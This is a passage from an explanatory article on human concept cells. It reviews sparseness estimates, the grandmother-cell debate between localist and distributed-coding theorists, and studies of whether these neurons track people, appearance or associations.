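| 4 or more | 15 | fewer than 1 | 19 |

If every unit responds to the same share of pictures, the best-fitting share is 0.26 per cent. This model predicts twice as many units that respond to only one picture as the team observed, and almost none that respond to four or more. It scores 510 on a standard measure of misfit, where a good fit would score about 4. Adding a group of cells that never respond reduces the score to 20, but the model then predicts too few units that respond to exactly one picture. The two-population model scores 2.3, about what chance alone would produce. In this model, 6 or 7 per cent of the units respond to 2.6 per cent of pictures, and the rest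 respond to about 0.1 per cent.

If a patient knows 20,000 things, a unit in the busy minority responds to about 520 of them and a unit in the quiet majority to about 20. Most quiet units respond to none of the pictures in a session, so the busy ones make up about 40 per cent of responsive units even though they are a small fraction of all units. But about six in seven of the units that respond to exactly one picture come from the quiet majority. The cells that look most like grandmother cells are therefore probably more selective than the 0.54 per cent estimate implies, though most would still respond to about 20 things.

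Multi-units make the quiet cells look busier than they are, so Magyar and Collins also corrected for them, assuming that about two thirds of the units contained two neurons each. The quiet majority then grew to 96 per cent of hippocampal neurons, and its *a* fell to 0.06 per cent, or 12 things in 20,000. Completely silent cells could lower that *a* further, perhaps by a factor of ten, but they would hardly affect the *a* of the busy group, whose members almost always respond to something in a session.

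Even the lower figure doesn't reveal how many things a neuron codes for, because one picture may bring several things to mind. Magyar and Collins express this in a formula:

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts

They use "concept" broadly enough to include memories of particular events, and suggest that a person may have a million of them. If *a* is 0.06 per cent, the number of concepts each cell codes for multiplied by the number active at once must be 600. Each cell might help code 600 concepts, with one active at a time, or code for only one concept while every picture activates 600. Any combination in between fits equally well, such as 30 concepts per cell and 20 active at once. A cell that fires to both Aniston and Kudrow might code for two women, or for one memory of an episode of *Friends* that either of them calls up. The estimate does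 rule out the simplest version of a grandmother code, in which each picture activates one concept and each cell codes for one.

There is strong evidence that sparseness varies widely between cells, but weaker evidence that the cells form exactly two groups. Magyar and Collins acknowledge that several populations with similar values of *a* would fit about as well as one, particularly among the quiet cells. The groups also needn't be different types of neuron. A cell that is nearly silent when the patient sees film stars might respond often to pieces of music. If so, the division between busy and quiet cells would depend on the subjects tested.

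### A study that found much broader responses

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) reported a much higher figure in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. They suspected that showing the same pictures repeatedly makes neurons more selective, so they had patients view objects in a single, more natural session. On average, each of the 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26 per cent of the objects, nearly fifty times the 0.54 per cent estimate. In the hippocampus, 28 per cent of neurons coded for several objects and 18 per cent for only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30 and 19 per cent.

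One explanation, which Valdez and colleagues had in mind, is that Waydo's estimate might describe neurons that have become more selective with practice, since it comes from sessions in which each picture appeared six times. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2017) offer another in *Scene-selective coding by single neurons in the human parahippocampal cortex*. They suggest that Valdez and colleagues used a less conservative criterion for a response and so gave up selectivity for sensitivity. If random fluctuations meet a criterion for 5 per cent of pictures, a neuron with no preferences will seem to respond to about five pictures in a hundred, and will be counted as coding for several objects.

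Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could separate them by applying one criterion to the same neurons' early and late responses to each picture. Until someone does, the 26 per cent figure gives good reason to doubt that *a* has a single value independent of method. It is only weak evidence that typical MTL neurons respond strongly to a quarter of everything a person knows.

Researchers also use the word "sparseness" for a different quantity, which can be high even for very selective neurons. It is the square of a neuron's average firing rate across the pictures, divided by the average of its squared rates. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for one picture in a hundred and is silent for the rest. Both definitions give 1 per cent. If the neuron fires at 2 spikes per second for the other 99 pictures, counting the pictures that exceed a threshold between 2 and 10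 still gives 1 per cent, but the rate formula gives 87 per cent. Magyar and Collins use this difference to explain why the average of 34 per cent reported in a study of the monkey hippocampus does not contradict their own estimate of about 0.1 per cent.

A small set of pictures biases the result in the opposite direction, making cells look more specific than they are. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) describes an experiment with about six pictures. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if it responded significantly more to one picture than to all the others. By that standard, 45 per cent of hippocampal units and 53 per cent of entorhinal units were selective. The researchers point out that this selectivity holds only relative to the pictures they used.

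### Scenes in the parahippocampal cortex

Sparseness also differs between parts of the MTL. The two-population model fits the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex well, the amygdala less well, and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. Mormann and colleagues recorded 1,998 units in 24 patients, including 630 in the parahippocampal cortex, and their results suggest why this region is different. They separated pictures of scenes, which show a spatial layout such as a horizon or the corner of a room, from pictures that don't show one.

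In the parahippocampal cortex, 176 units responded to at least one scene, and 49 of these (28 per cent) responded to at least a quarter of all the scenes shown. Only one of the 119 scene-responsive units in the hippocampus, and three of the 62 in the entorhinal cortex, responded to that many. Parahippocampal units were much more selective for pictures without a spatial layout. Of the units that responded to such pictures, only about 8 per cent responded to a quarter of an equally large set.

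A parahippocampal neuron can therefore have a high *a* for scenes and a low *a* for people. Its average *a* over a session depends on the mix of pictures, and in these sessions three quarters of the pictures showed people. Simple visual features don't account for the preference for scenes. Mormann and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise scenes from edges and similar local detail, then compared the pictures it misclassified. The neurons still responded more strongly to scenes it had labelled as non-scenes than to non-scenes it had labelled as scenes.

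Mormann and colleagues suggest that a denser code is useful here because people constantly enter places they have never seen, and the brain can't have a dedicated cell for each one. The parahippocampal cortex sends its output to the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus, where responses to individual scenes are much sparser. This resembles the arrangement Collins and Jin expected, in which a distributed code feeds a sparser one, although the cells in the sparser code need not be grandmother cells.

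### Cells that respond to a remembered event

The hippocampus also stores memories of single events, known as episodic memories, so some of the things a neuron responds to may be events rather than people or objects. Neurons that respond to events are hard to find by showing a picture six times, because each showing is a new event, and a neuron that codes for the first one might not fire on every later one.

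*Coding of episodic memory in the human hippocampus* (Wixted, Goldinger and colleagues, 2018) therefore showed each word only twice, first as new and then as a repeat. Five of the six researchers in the Valdez study also worked on this one. Twenty patients judged whether each word was new or old while the team recorded 243 single hippocampal neurons. The team pooled the spike counts from all neurons and trials rather than testing each neuron separately. They then ranked the counts for new words and for repeated words, and compared the two lists rank by rank.

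In the left hippocampus, the lists matched closely except at the top, where the counts for repeated words were much higher. When the researchers removed the highest 2.5 per cent of counts from each list, the difference in spread disappeared. The remaining counts were slightly lower for repeated words than for new ones, as if the few active neurons were inhibiting the others. A neuron typically responded strongly to two or three of the roughly one hundred repeated words, and different words drove different small groups of neurons.

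Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for the same pattern in another group's recordings of patients who studied pictures and later had to recognise them. The recordings included 736 hippocampal neurons. The highest counts were again larger for studied pictures than for new ones, and this time removing only the top 0.25 per cent of measurements (about 180 of 72,538) eliminated the difference. The difference in the hippocampus was not statistically significant across all studied pictures (p = 0.070), but it was significant for pictures that patients remembered (p = 0.036) and absent for those they forgot. There was no such effect in the amygdala.

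The two studies disagree about whether the pattern depends on the patient remembering the item. In the 2018 study it was much the same whether or not patients correctly recognised a repeated word, but in the 2025 study it appeared only for remembered pictures. The later result fits the theory better, because a signal for a retrieved memory should depend on whether the patient remembers, but its statistics are weaker. Neither study is evidence that a particular neuron would respond to a particular item again, because both rely on the shape of the pooled distribution.

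The 2.5 and 0.25 per cent figures are the shares of neuron-item measurements that had to be removed before old and new items looked alike, not estimates of *a* for people and objects. They suggest that very few hippocampal neurons respond strongly to any one remembered event, but they don't show how much the groups of neurons for different events overlap. Tallman and colleagues favour largely separate groups. They present their results as a rebuttal of the view that memories share concept cells, so that two memories involving the same person would have neurons in common, but they accept that their data can't exclude some overlap.

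## Are concept cells grandmother cells?

A typical concept cell probably responds to between a dozen and a hundred of the things a patient knows. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that codes for exactly one familiar thing. Defenders of the idea don't think such a neuron has to respond to only that thing, so they don't accept that these multiple responses rule out concept cells as grandmother cells. Their opponents reply that this leaves the idea too vague to test.

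### Konorski, Lettvin and Barlow

The idea is slightly older than its name. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed it in 1967, as Gross recounts in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (2002). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recently found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns, and Konorski knew of patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after damage to part of the cortex. He inferred that visual processing ends in "gnostic units", single neurons that each respond to one complex thing, such as a face or a hand. Gross and his colleagues, who had read Konorski, soon reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that responded selectively to hands or faces. But even the most selective face cells usually respond to several faces, some more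 weakly than others.

The name comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether seen in a photograph, in a caricature or in person. The surgeon removes them all from the brain of Alexander Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a then-new novel by Philip Roth. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he used to eat on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The story leaves unclear whether the neurons represent mothers in general or one particular mother, and this ambiguity still causes trouble. The neurons seem to respond to any mother, but Portnoy still has the general idea of a mother after losing them and forgets only his own.

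In 1972 the vision scientist Horace Barlow argued that a single cell could not represent everything a person perceives in a complex object, and proposed that a small group of "cardinal cells" does so. He chose the name because cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them, and William James had imagined in 1890 a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain's hierarchy. Barlow later became more open to grandmother cells. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes him as saying in 2009 that they exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

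The original idea of a grandmother cell allowed a person to be represented by many neurons, not just one. Lettvin's surgeon removed thousands of cells, and Gross's definition allows many cells for the same grandmother, so that a person could lose one or two and still recognise her. The recordings also make the one-neuron version very unlikely. If each of a hundred people and things had just one neuron among the billion or so in the MTL, a session that records 47 units would have about one chance in 200,000 of including any of those neurons.

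### Bowers's defence

Few scientists defended grandmother cells when the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers published *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) in Psychological Review. He challenged parallel distributed processing (PDP), an approach that models the mind with neural networks. As he described it, PDP holds that the mind codes knowledge in a distributed way.

Bowers distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for, and wrote that the critical question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing". A neuron that codes for someone's grandmother might also fire weakly in response to a woman who looks like her, without coding for that woman. Bowers told Discover (2009) that related inputs could activate the neuron up to a threshold, and that only activity above the threshold would identify the grandmother.

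He also thought that the recordings counted against PDP. A neuron in a dense code should respond to many of the faces in any experiment. Bowers told the magazine that he was struck by the discovery of "a neuron that responds to only one face out of a hundred". This is a sound argument against dense codes, because a unit that is active for half of all people has practically no chance of responding to exactly one in a hundred.

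### Where the knowledge is

Plaut and McClelland replied in the same journal in 2010. They objected that Bowers never defined "codes for", and suggested he must be talking about where a system stores its knowledge. A PDP model stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections between units, while a pattern of activity is only the model's current interpretation of an input.

Their example is the word "time" in the reading model described earlier. When the model receives "time" as input, it activates the units for the four letters, the word unit for "time" and, more weakly, the units for similar words such as "tame". Although many units are active, the knowledge that these letters form a word is stored only in the connections between the "time" unit and its letter units. If the "time" unit is removed, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word.

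The example helps Bowers by giving "codes for" a clear meaning. The unit for "tame" responds to "time" but doesn't code for it. But the example also weakens his use of the recordings, because all his evidence is about activity. Both localist and distributed knowledge can produce activity in many units, so an experimenter who sees only the activity can't tell which kind produced it. She would have to trace the neuron's connections or see what the patient forgets without that neuron.

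Plaut and McClelland also point out that Bowers's hypothesis is about how people visually recognise faces, words and objects, so cells in the hippocampus aren't direct evidence for or against it. H.M. could still recognise people after losing most of his MTL, which suggests that the knowledge needed for recognition is not only in the MTL.

"Codes for X" could also mean that an observer can read X from the unit, which is a much weaker claim. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, imagine a machine that measures customers' health and serves them pie, salad, noodles or steak. One unit in its network learns to predict the choice but is connected only to a coloured light. An observer could read the customer's meal from that unit, yet the machine would serve the same food without that unit. They accept that grandmother cells may exist, and think arguments over the definition distract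 from the question of whether the cells do anything.

### Sparse codes and related things

Bowers divided distributed codes into three types. In a dense code, many units are active at once and each responds to unrelated things. In a coarse code, many units are active and each responds to similar things. In a sparse code, few units are active and each responds to unrelated things.

Plaut and McClelland replied that this classification mixes two separate dimensions. One is sparsity, the fraction of neurons that respond to a given thing. The other, which they call perplexity, is the degree to which a given neuron responds to unrelated things. Bowers's list omits one combination of the two, in which few neurons respond to each thing and each neuron responds to related things.

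Some concept cells fit this missing type. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website mentions three examples from the recordings. One neuron fired to two basketball players, another to the *Star Wars* characters Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and a third to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. But a sparse code can also have high perplexity, as in rodents, where some hippocampal cells respond to unconnected places in two very similar environments.

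More importantly for the dispute, PDP doesn't require dense codes. Its models learn their own representations, and how dense these are depends on the task. When similar inputs need similar outputs, the models tend to learn denser codes, which help them generalise. When similar inputs need quite different outputs, as in recognising words and faces, they tend to learn sparser codes, which reduce interference. Bowers cites six researchers as treating dense coding as central to PDP, but Plaut and McClelland note that four of them advocate localist codes.

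Selective neurons are therefore evidence against dense codes but not against distributed codes in general. However, if PDP is compatible with codes of any density, finding that a code is dense or sparse doesn't support PDP either. Such a finding could only support a specific model that predicts how sparse the code for a given task should be.

Plaut and McClelland also point out that a neuron that seems selective might respond to stimuli that weren't tested. In one study of 850 monkey neurons and 27 faces, one neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That neuron might also respond to some of the faces outside the set, which a localist would naturally say the other 849 neurons code for.

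### Room for 500 things

Waydo and colleagues estimated that each MTL neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects. Bowers suggested that these might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that this contradicts the definition of *a*, the fraction of distinct things a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to only one of U distinct things, *a* is 1/U. With *a* between 0.2 and 1 per cent, there could be at most 1/0.002, or 500, things altogether, which is far too few.

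Counting neurons leads to the same result. At 0.2 per cent, each object activates about two million of the billion neurons in the MTL. If each neuron could respond to only one object, there would be enough neurons for only 500 objects.

The argument refutes Bowers's reading of that estimate, but the limit depends on *a*. Magyar and Collins later estimated a value of about 0.1 per cent for the quiet majority of hippocampal units, which allows 1,000 things. Their correction for multi-units raises the limit to about 1,700. If completely silent cells reduce *a* by another factor of ten, the limit rises to about 17,000, which is within the range of 10,000 to 30,000 objects that an adult may recognise. The quietest cells could therefore still be grandmother cells, but the cells that respond often enough for researchers to study in detail probably aren't. Simon Thorpe, who is sympathetic to the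 idea of grandmother cells, acknowledges a similar problem in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, where he writes that the hit rate for finding such neurons "seems too high".

Bowers could still say that a cell responds to a hundred things but codes for only one. However, a threshold could pick out that one only if the cell responded more weakly to the others. In the 2018 experiment by Rey, De Falco and colleagues, the other responses usually weren't measurably weaker. Some real differences may have been too small to detect, but Bowers's theory requires a difference large enough for the brain to use.

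### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland's most basic objection is that no principle determines what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case, because she is a single person whom her grandchild sees often. They contrast her with a piece of toast they imagine Bowers eating on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other toast.

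A localist can answer that one unit stands for toast in general, just as the "time" unit stands for every printed instance of the word. But toast varies in its bread, how brown it is and whether it has butter or Marmite on it. However finely the theory divides toast into types, each with its own unit, the units won't represent some differences that sometimes matter. The localist could instead give every piece of toast its own unit and let all of those units help to recognise the next piece. Plaut and McClelland argue that the knowledge used to recognise toast is then spread over many units, so it is no longer localist.

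In his 2010 reply, Bowers discussed another of their examples, a tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table. He argued that McClelland needs a separate unit for that tulip only if he can identify it among other tulips. Otherwise a unit for tulips in general is enough, and it identifies the flower as a tulip when its activity passes a threshold. The particular look of each tulip might come from all the neurons active at every level of the visual system.

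Plaut and McClelland raised the tulip objection to ask how to decide which things have their own unit. Bowers, in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, misdescribes it as a claim that the brain has too few neurons. One answer to their question is that anything a person can identify has its own unit, but what someone can identify depends on training and on the task. A florist may name ten varieties of tulip and still sort them only by colour when arranging a bouquet. The reply also relies on a pattern over many neurons to distinguish one tulip from another. This is consistent with localist theory, which allows distributed codes at other levels, but it is also a concession that people perceive many differences for which they have no dedicated unit.

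The psychologist Max Coltheart raised a different problem in a comment under the post. Bowers had described grandmother cells as coding for "familiar categories", but a category is a class of things and somebody's grandmother is an individual. By Coltheart's definition, a cell that responds to a category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell, so a unit for tulips in general might be localist without being one.

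The same difficulty arises with the neuron that fired to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Someone could say that it codes for one thing, the Jedi, an order of knights that includes both characters. Any neuron codes for "one thing" if researchers can choose the thing after seeing the results. But the Jedi description is a hypothesis about the neuron, and not just a summary of its past responses, if it is used to predict responses to new pictures. If it is right, the neuron should respond to other Jedi the patient knows and not to the rest of the *Star Wars* cast.

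### Measuring sparseness instead

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, discoverers of the Aniston neuron, also rejected Bowers's conclusion, though they praised him for connecting psychological models with recordings. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they argued that the distinction between distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes is hard to apply to real data. They placed these codes on one continuum and proposed describing each by its sparseness. They also doubted that the whole brain uses a single code. On their reading of the evidence, early sensory areas may use distributed codes, while later areas use sparser and more invariant ones.

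The claim about different areas is empirical, and the differences between the parahippocampal cortex and the hippocampus described earlier are consistent with it. Replacing the categories with a number is also useful, because researchers can estimate *a* without agreeing on what a grandmother cell is. But the number leaves out some of what the two sides disagree about. A neuron that responds to twenty members of a patient's family has the same *a* as one that responds to twenty unrelated people, but a very different perplexity. The number also doesn't show whether the rest of the brain depends on knowledge held by a neuron.

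### A localist network that looks distributed

Other critics of grandmother cells measured how much information a group of neurons carries. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings of 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys that looked at 20 faces, and extrapolated to larger numbers of simulated faces. They estimated that N neurons can distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50 per cent accuracy. By this formula, five neurons can distinguish 12 faces and ten can distinguish 48. If each neuron signalled only its own face, the number of faces would grow in proportion to N. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

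In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) argues that this doesn't follow. His grandmother and great-aunt looked alike, and neither looked like the wrestler Giant Haystacks. A unit that codes for his great-aunt would therefore respond more strongly to his grandmother than to the wrestler, and an observer could use it to tell those two apart, even though it codes for neither. With several such units, each preferring a different face, the observer could distinguish many more faces than there are units.

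Page tested this in a simulated face-recognition network that he had built to be localist. The stimuli came from 110 photographs of faces, each reduced to 50 numbers. He applied the same information measures to the network and found the same exponential growth as in the monkeys, so such growth does not prove that a code is distributed.

The simulation also shows how much depends on the definition of a localist code. Page requires at least one unit that responds maximally to each familiar thing, but even a random code could meet that requirement alone. If a billion neurons responded to 20,000 things with random strengths, about 50,000 neurons would respond most strongly to each thing, yet nobody would call the code localist. Page also requires the maximal response to signal that the thing has been detected, in whatever sense matters for the task. This second condition rules out the random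 code, but it concerns how the rest of the brain uses the neuron, which can't be established by recording the neuron's responses.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex respond to individual dimensions of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 of these neurons together encode a human face. They presented this as evidence against the assumption that single cells encode individual faces. In his blog post, Bowers objected that the monkeys didn't know the people in the pictures. Grandmother cells are supposed to code for familiar things, so no version of the theory predicts that a monkey has a neuron for an unfamiliar human.

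Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend this criticism to the whole field in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. They argue that the main evidence against grandmother cells, the failure to find neurons selective for unfamiliar stimuli, is irrelevant. The objection to Chang and Tsao's conclusion is fair, because their results show how the brain can describe a new face. People might need such a system even if they also had a grandmother cell for everyone they knew.

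But the objection doesn't apply to the recordings from epilepsy patients, which used familiar people and places. The difficulty with those is where they were made. Bowers and colleagues propose that grandmother cells are in the visual system and identify things, but the patients' concept cells were recorded in the MTL, which is mainly a memory system and which H.M. largely did without when he recognised people. Chang and Tsao did record in the right kind of area, but they showed unfamiliar faces.

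### Is a concept cell the same idea under another name?

Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats grandmother cells as a failed idea. Nobody disproved it, but she thinks it was never clear enough to test properly. It was unclear whether the cells respond only to sight or also to voice or smell, and whether they stand for one particular grandmother or any grandmother.

She also argues that concept cells belong to a different theory from grandmother cells. In her account, grandmother cells came from the belief that the brain builds up objects from simpler parts, stage by stage. The recordings instead suggest a sparse code shaped by learned associations, in which a neuron that responds to Aniston also responds to her co-star. Barwich accuses those who revive grandmother cells of adjusting the definition to fit each new observation. Her main example is Asim Roy, a researcher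 in information systems. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) argues that dense codes are the only distributed codes worth considering for abstract concepts, and that no one has found one anywhere in the brain. Barwich answers that plenty of evidence supports distributed codes.

In a commentary that borrows the title of Barwich's article, *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy (2020) replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing. Researchers describe both as selective and as responding to the same thing through different senses, and a cell that connects a face with a voice must have learned an association. Roy is right that the original idea was not purely visual. Gross calls the first version of the grandmother cell multimodal and treats it as almost identical to Konorski's gnostic unit, which Barwich regards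 as a different idea. Barwich may be right about how concept cells acquire their preferences, but a neuron could code for exactly one person whether it learned to do so by association or through a hierarchy of visual features.

A neuron's activity can have a meaning even if the neuron is part of a population code. Roy's other main argument fails because he claims that this is impossible. In the reading model, each letter unit has a clear meaning and is also part of the patterns for many words. An observer could likewise learn a great deal from one concept cell about what a patient is looking at, even if the cell is only one member of the pattern that identifies the person or object.

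### Five definitions and what the recordings show

The answer to whether concept cells are grandmother cells changes with the definition.

| What a grandmother cell has to do | What the evidence suggests about concept cells |
|---|---|
| Be the only neuron for its thing | Almost certainly not, because researchers find them too easily |
| Respond to exactly one thing, as other neurons may also do | Probably not for most cells, though the quietest ones might |
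| Respond most strongly to one familiar thing and more weakly to similar things | Possible for some cells, but others respond about equally to two things |
| Respond to one thing among those tested, across pictures and names | Yes, for somewhere between under 1 and about 6 per cent of recorded units |
| Hold the knowledge needed to recognise its thing | Recordings alone can't show this, and H.M.'s case makes it unlikely in the MTL |

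Experiments can answer the question in each row of the table, but they can't settle which row to choose. Roy and Barwich could therefore agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to call the cells grandmother cells. The third row is the closest to what Bowers and Page defend, and better experiments could test it. Researchers could measure a neuron's responses to its preferred person and to many similar or related people, with enough repetitions to detect modest differences in strength. They would also have to record in the visual cortex, where the theory's defenders place the cells, while the subject looks at familiar faces. Bowers and colleagues also propose measuring how selective the units are in existing working models that identify faces and objects with grandmother cells, and comparing this with the selectivity of neurons that respond to stimuli the subject can identify.

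## Is a concept cell tuned to a person, an appearance or an association?

The neuron that fired to Jennifer Aniston also fired to Lisa Kudrow. It might code for Aniston, with the response to Kudrow as a by-product. It might be tuned to an appearance, since both are fair-haired women of similar age. Or it might be tuned to an association, since both starred in *Friends*. The recording fits all three labels, as would the activations of an artificial unit that responded to the same two women. To choose between them, researchers need stimuli that should make the neuron fire if one label is correct but not if the others are.

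### Related people and places

Quian Quiroga and his collaborators have long favoured the view that concept cells are tuned to associations. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) tested whether neurons that respond to several things tend to respond to related ones. They used recordings from 49 patients who saw about 100 pictures per session of people and places they knew. 261 units responded to more than one picture, and these units responded to three on average.

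To measure association, the researchers asked 12 of the patients to rate how closely they related the people and places in a small set of pictures. The full sets contained too many pairs to rate, so the researchers used a web search engine to compare the number of pages that mentioned both names with the numbers that mentioned each one. The two measures agreed best for strongly associated pairs, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton.

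By both measures, two pictures that drove the same neuron were more closely associated, on average, than two pictures when only one drove it. For example, one hippocampal neuron fired to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. Imperfect spike sorting is unlikely to have produced this result. Different neurons on the same electrode did not tend to respond to related things, so mixing their spikes would have weakened the effect.

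A neuron that responds to one picture is more likely to respond to another if the two things pictured are closely associated, but the tendency is weak. The probability of a response to the second picture was about 4 per cent for strongly associated things and about 1 per cent for weakly associated ones. One neuron fired to two of the researchers working with the patient but not to a third, who was just as closely associated with the other two.

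A patient who sees one *Friends* actress might also think of the other, so the neuron could code for only one of them and fire whenever the patient is reminded of her. De Falco and colleagues consider this unlikely because the responses began after 253 milliseconds on average, whereas neurons in an earlier experiment took about 409 milliseconds to respond when patients recalled a picture from a cue.

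The researchers also compared the pictures pixel by pixel and found that association explained the shared responses better than visual similarity did. But this comparison is a poor measure of whether two people look alike, because even two photographs of the same woman from different angles and in different light can have very different pixels.

### Faces that look alike

A network trained to recognise faces gives a better measure of resemblance. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* to argue that many neurons that respond to several people are tuned to how those people look. De Falco is also a co-author of this study.

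The team showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Each photograph appeared once, apart from occasional immediate repeats that the patients had to report by pressing a button. The analysis covered 1,577 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. A neuron counted as an "identity neuron" if its firing differed significantly between the 50 celebrities and its average response to at least one of them was two standard deviations above its average for all 50. Of the 155 neurons that qualified, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, usually two or three.

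The researchers then made a map of the faces without brain recordings. They ran each photograph through VGG-Face, a network trained to identify people, and recorded the unit activations in one of its later layers. Similar faces produce similar activations. A program called t-SNE then placed the 500 photographs on a flat map, keeping those with similar activations close together. On this map, the ten photographs of each celebrity formed a cluster, men and women lay towards opposite ends, and darker-skinned faces were concentrated in one corner.

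To find a neuron's tuning region, the researchers weighted each photograph on the map by the neuron's firing rate and smoothed the weights into a continuous surface. They then shuffled the firing rates among the photographs 1,000 times, making a new smoothed surface each time. A tuning region was any sufficiently large area where the real surface was significantly higher than the shuffled ones. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, all of those people lay in a single region. Faces in the same region shared a combination of visual features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness.

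The shuffling test doesn't show that these neurons are tuned to appearance. Shuffling individual photographs breaks up the cluster formed by each person's ten pictures, so a neuron that codes for two unrelated people could pass the test if they happened to be neighbours on the map. The 42 neurons are also the combined total from four maps, one for each of four network layers, and any single map yielded between 25 and 30.

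Responses to new faces provide a more informative test of the regions. The researchers showed patients 144 photographs of strangers and placed them on a shared map with the celebrities. For 26 neurons, the region found with the celebrities contained some of the strangers. These neurons fired more, on average, to strangers inside their region than to strangers outside it (p = 0.008). The patients didn't know these people, so they had no existing associations with them. But the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations), so a face's position on the map is a poor predictor of how strongly a neuron will respond to it. A stranger's face might also remind a patient of the celebrity it resembles, and MTL neurons can fire when a patient merely thinks of someone.

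An experiment with 300 computer-generated faces gave similar results. Of 658 neurons, 61 had tuning regions, more than expected by chance. This time the map came from the shape and skin-tone settings of the program that generated the faces, so the result doesn't depend on a face-recognition network.

### When resemblance and association go together

Five patients rated all 1,225 pairs of celebrities, first for how conceptually related they were and later for how alike they looked. The two sets of ratings were correlated (0.40 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the correlation was higher among 40 people from the general population (0.52). A neuron that responds to people who look alike will therefore often respond to people the patient considers related, whether it is tuned to appearance or to association.

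Cao and colleagues sorted 62 neurons from these patients, all of which responded to several people, by which measure could explain their preferences.

| What the preferred people had in common | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Resemblance only | 16 |
| Association only | 6 |
| Both | 21 |
| Neither | 19 |

So either label would fit a third of the neurons. The researchers also found neurons of the first three types when they reanalysed an earlier, public set of recordings in which the patients were familiar with all the faces.

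The web measure was less informative. For the 42 neurons whose preferred people clustered on the map, those people were no more closely associated than other pairs. The same was true of the neurons whose preferred people did not cluster, even though association would be the natural alternative explanation for their responses. The result for the 42 is therefore only weak evidence against association. The choice of pictures may partly explain why the measure showed no association in either group. Every patient in this study saw the same 50 celebrities, whereas De Falco and colleagues chose some pictures to suit each patient's interests.

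### The reply from Arruda and Quian Quiroga

Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt that these neurons are tuned to appearance. They object that each photograph appeared only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many responses could be false positives. They are right about the criterion. At the 5 per cent significance level that Cao and colleagues used, about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would appear to distinguish between people by chance. Requiring a response to be two standard deviations above the mean excludes few of those, because one of 50 averages will usually be that high. Up to half of the 155 identity neurons could therefore be false positives, although chance can't account for all of them. The objection about single presentations is weaker, because each celebrity appeared in ten different photographs.

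They also point out that the tuning regions have odd shapes, with many weak responses inside them and many strong ones outside. This fits the small effect for strangers' faces.

Their argument about timing is less convincing. They cite a delay of 438 milliseconds as too long for visual perception, but that was the delay in neurons that responded to a single person. The 42 neurons in dispute began to distinguish their preferred people after 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 milliseconds for neurons that followed association. Cao and colleagues infer that the MTL processes appearance before identity. But De Falco and colleagues measured a similar delay, 253 milliseconds, in neurons they believed were following association, so a delay of this length is compatible with either interpretation.

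Arruda and Quian Quiroga mainly object that conceptual links between the celebrities could have produced the clusters on the map. They describe a neuron that fired to photographs and the written name of Mr. T, who appeared in *Rocky III*, and to Dolph Lundgren, who appeared in *Rocky IV*. It did not fire to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Mr. T and Lundgren look nothing alike, so resemblance is not a plausible explanation. A neuron for *Rocky* characters in general should have fired to Stallone too, so Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the response to an association from the patient's own experience.

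But a narrower category would also fit, since both men played Rocky's opponents. If the neuron is tuned to that category, it should also fire to Carl Weathers, who played the opponent in the first two films. It would not necessarily fire to him if it is tuned to an association from the patient's experience.

Cao and colleagues accept that some neurons follow association, so the Mr. T neuron doesn't refute their account. Their best evidence that appearance matters is the responses to strangers and computer-generated faces, which conceptual links between celebrities can't easily explain. Appearance therefore probably has some influence on MTL neurons, but these responses don't show how many of the 42 are tuned to appearance rather than association.

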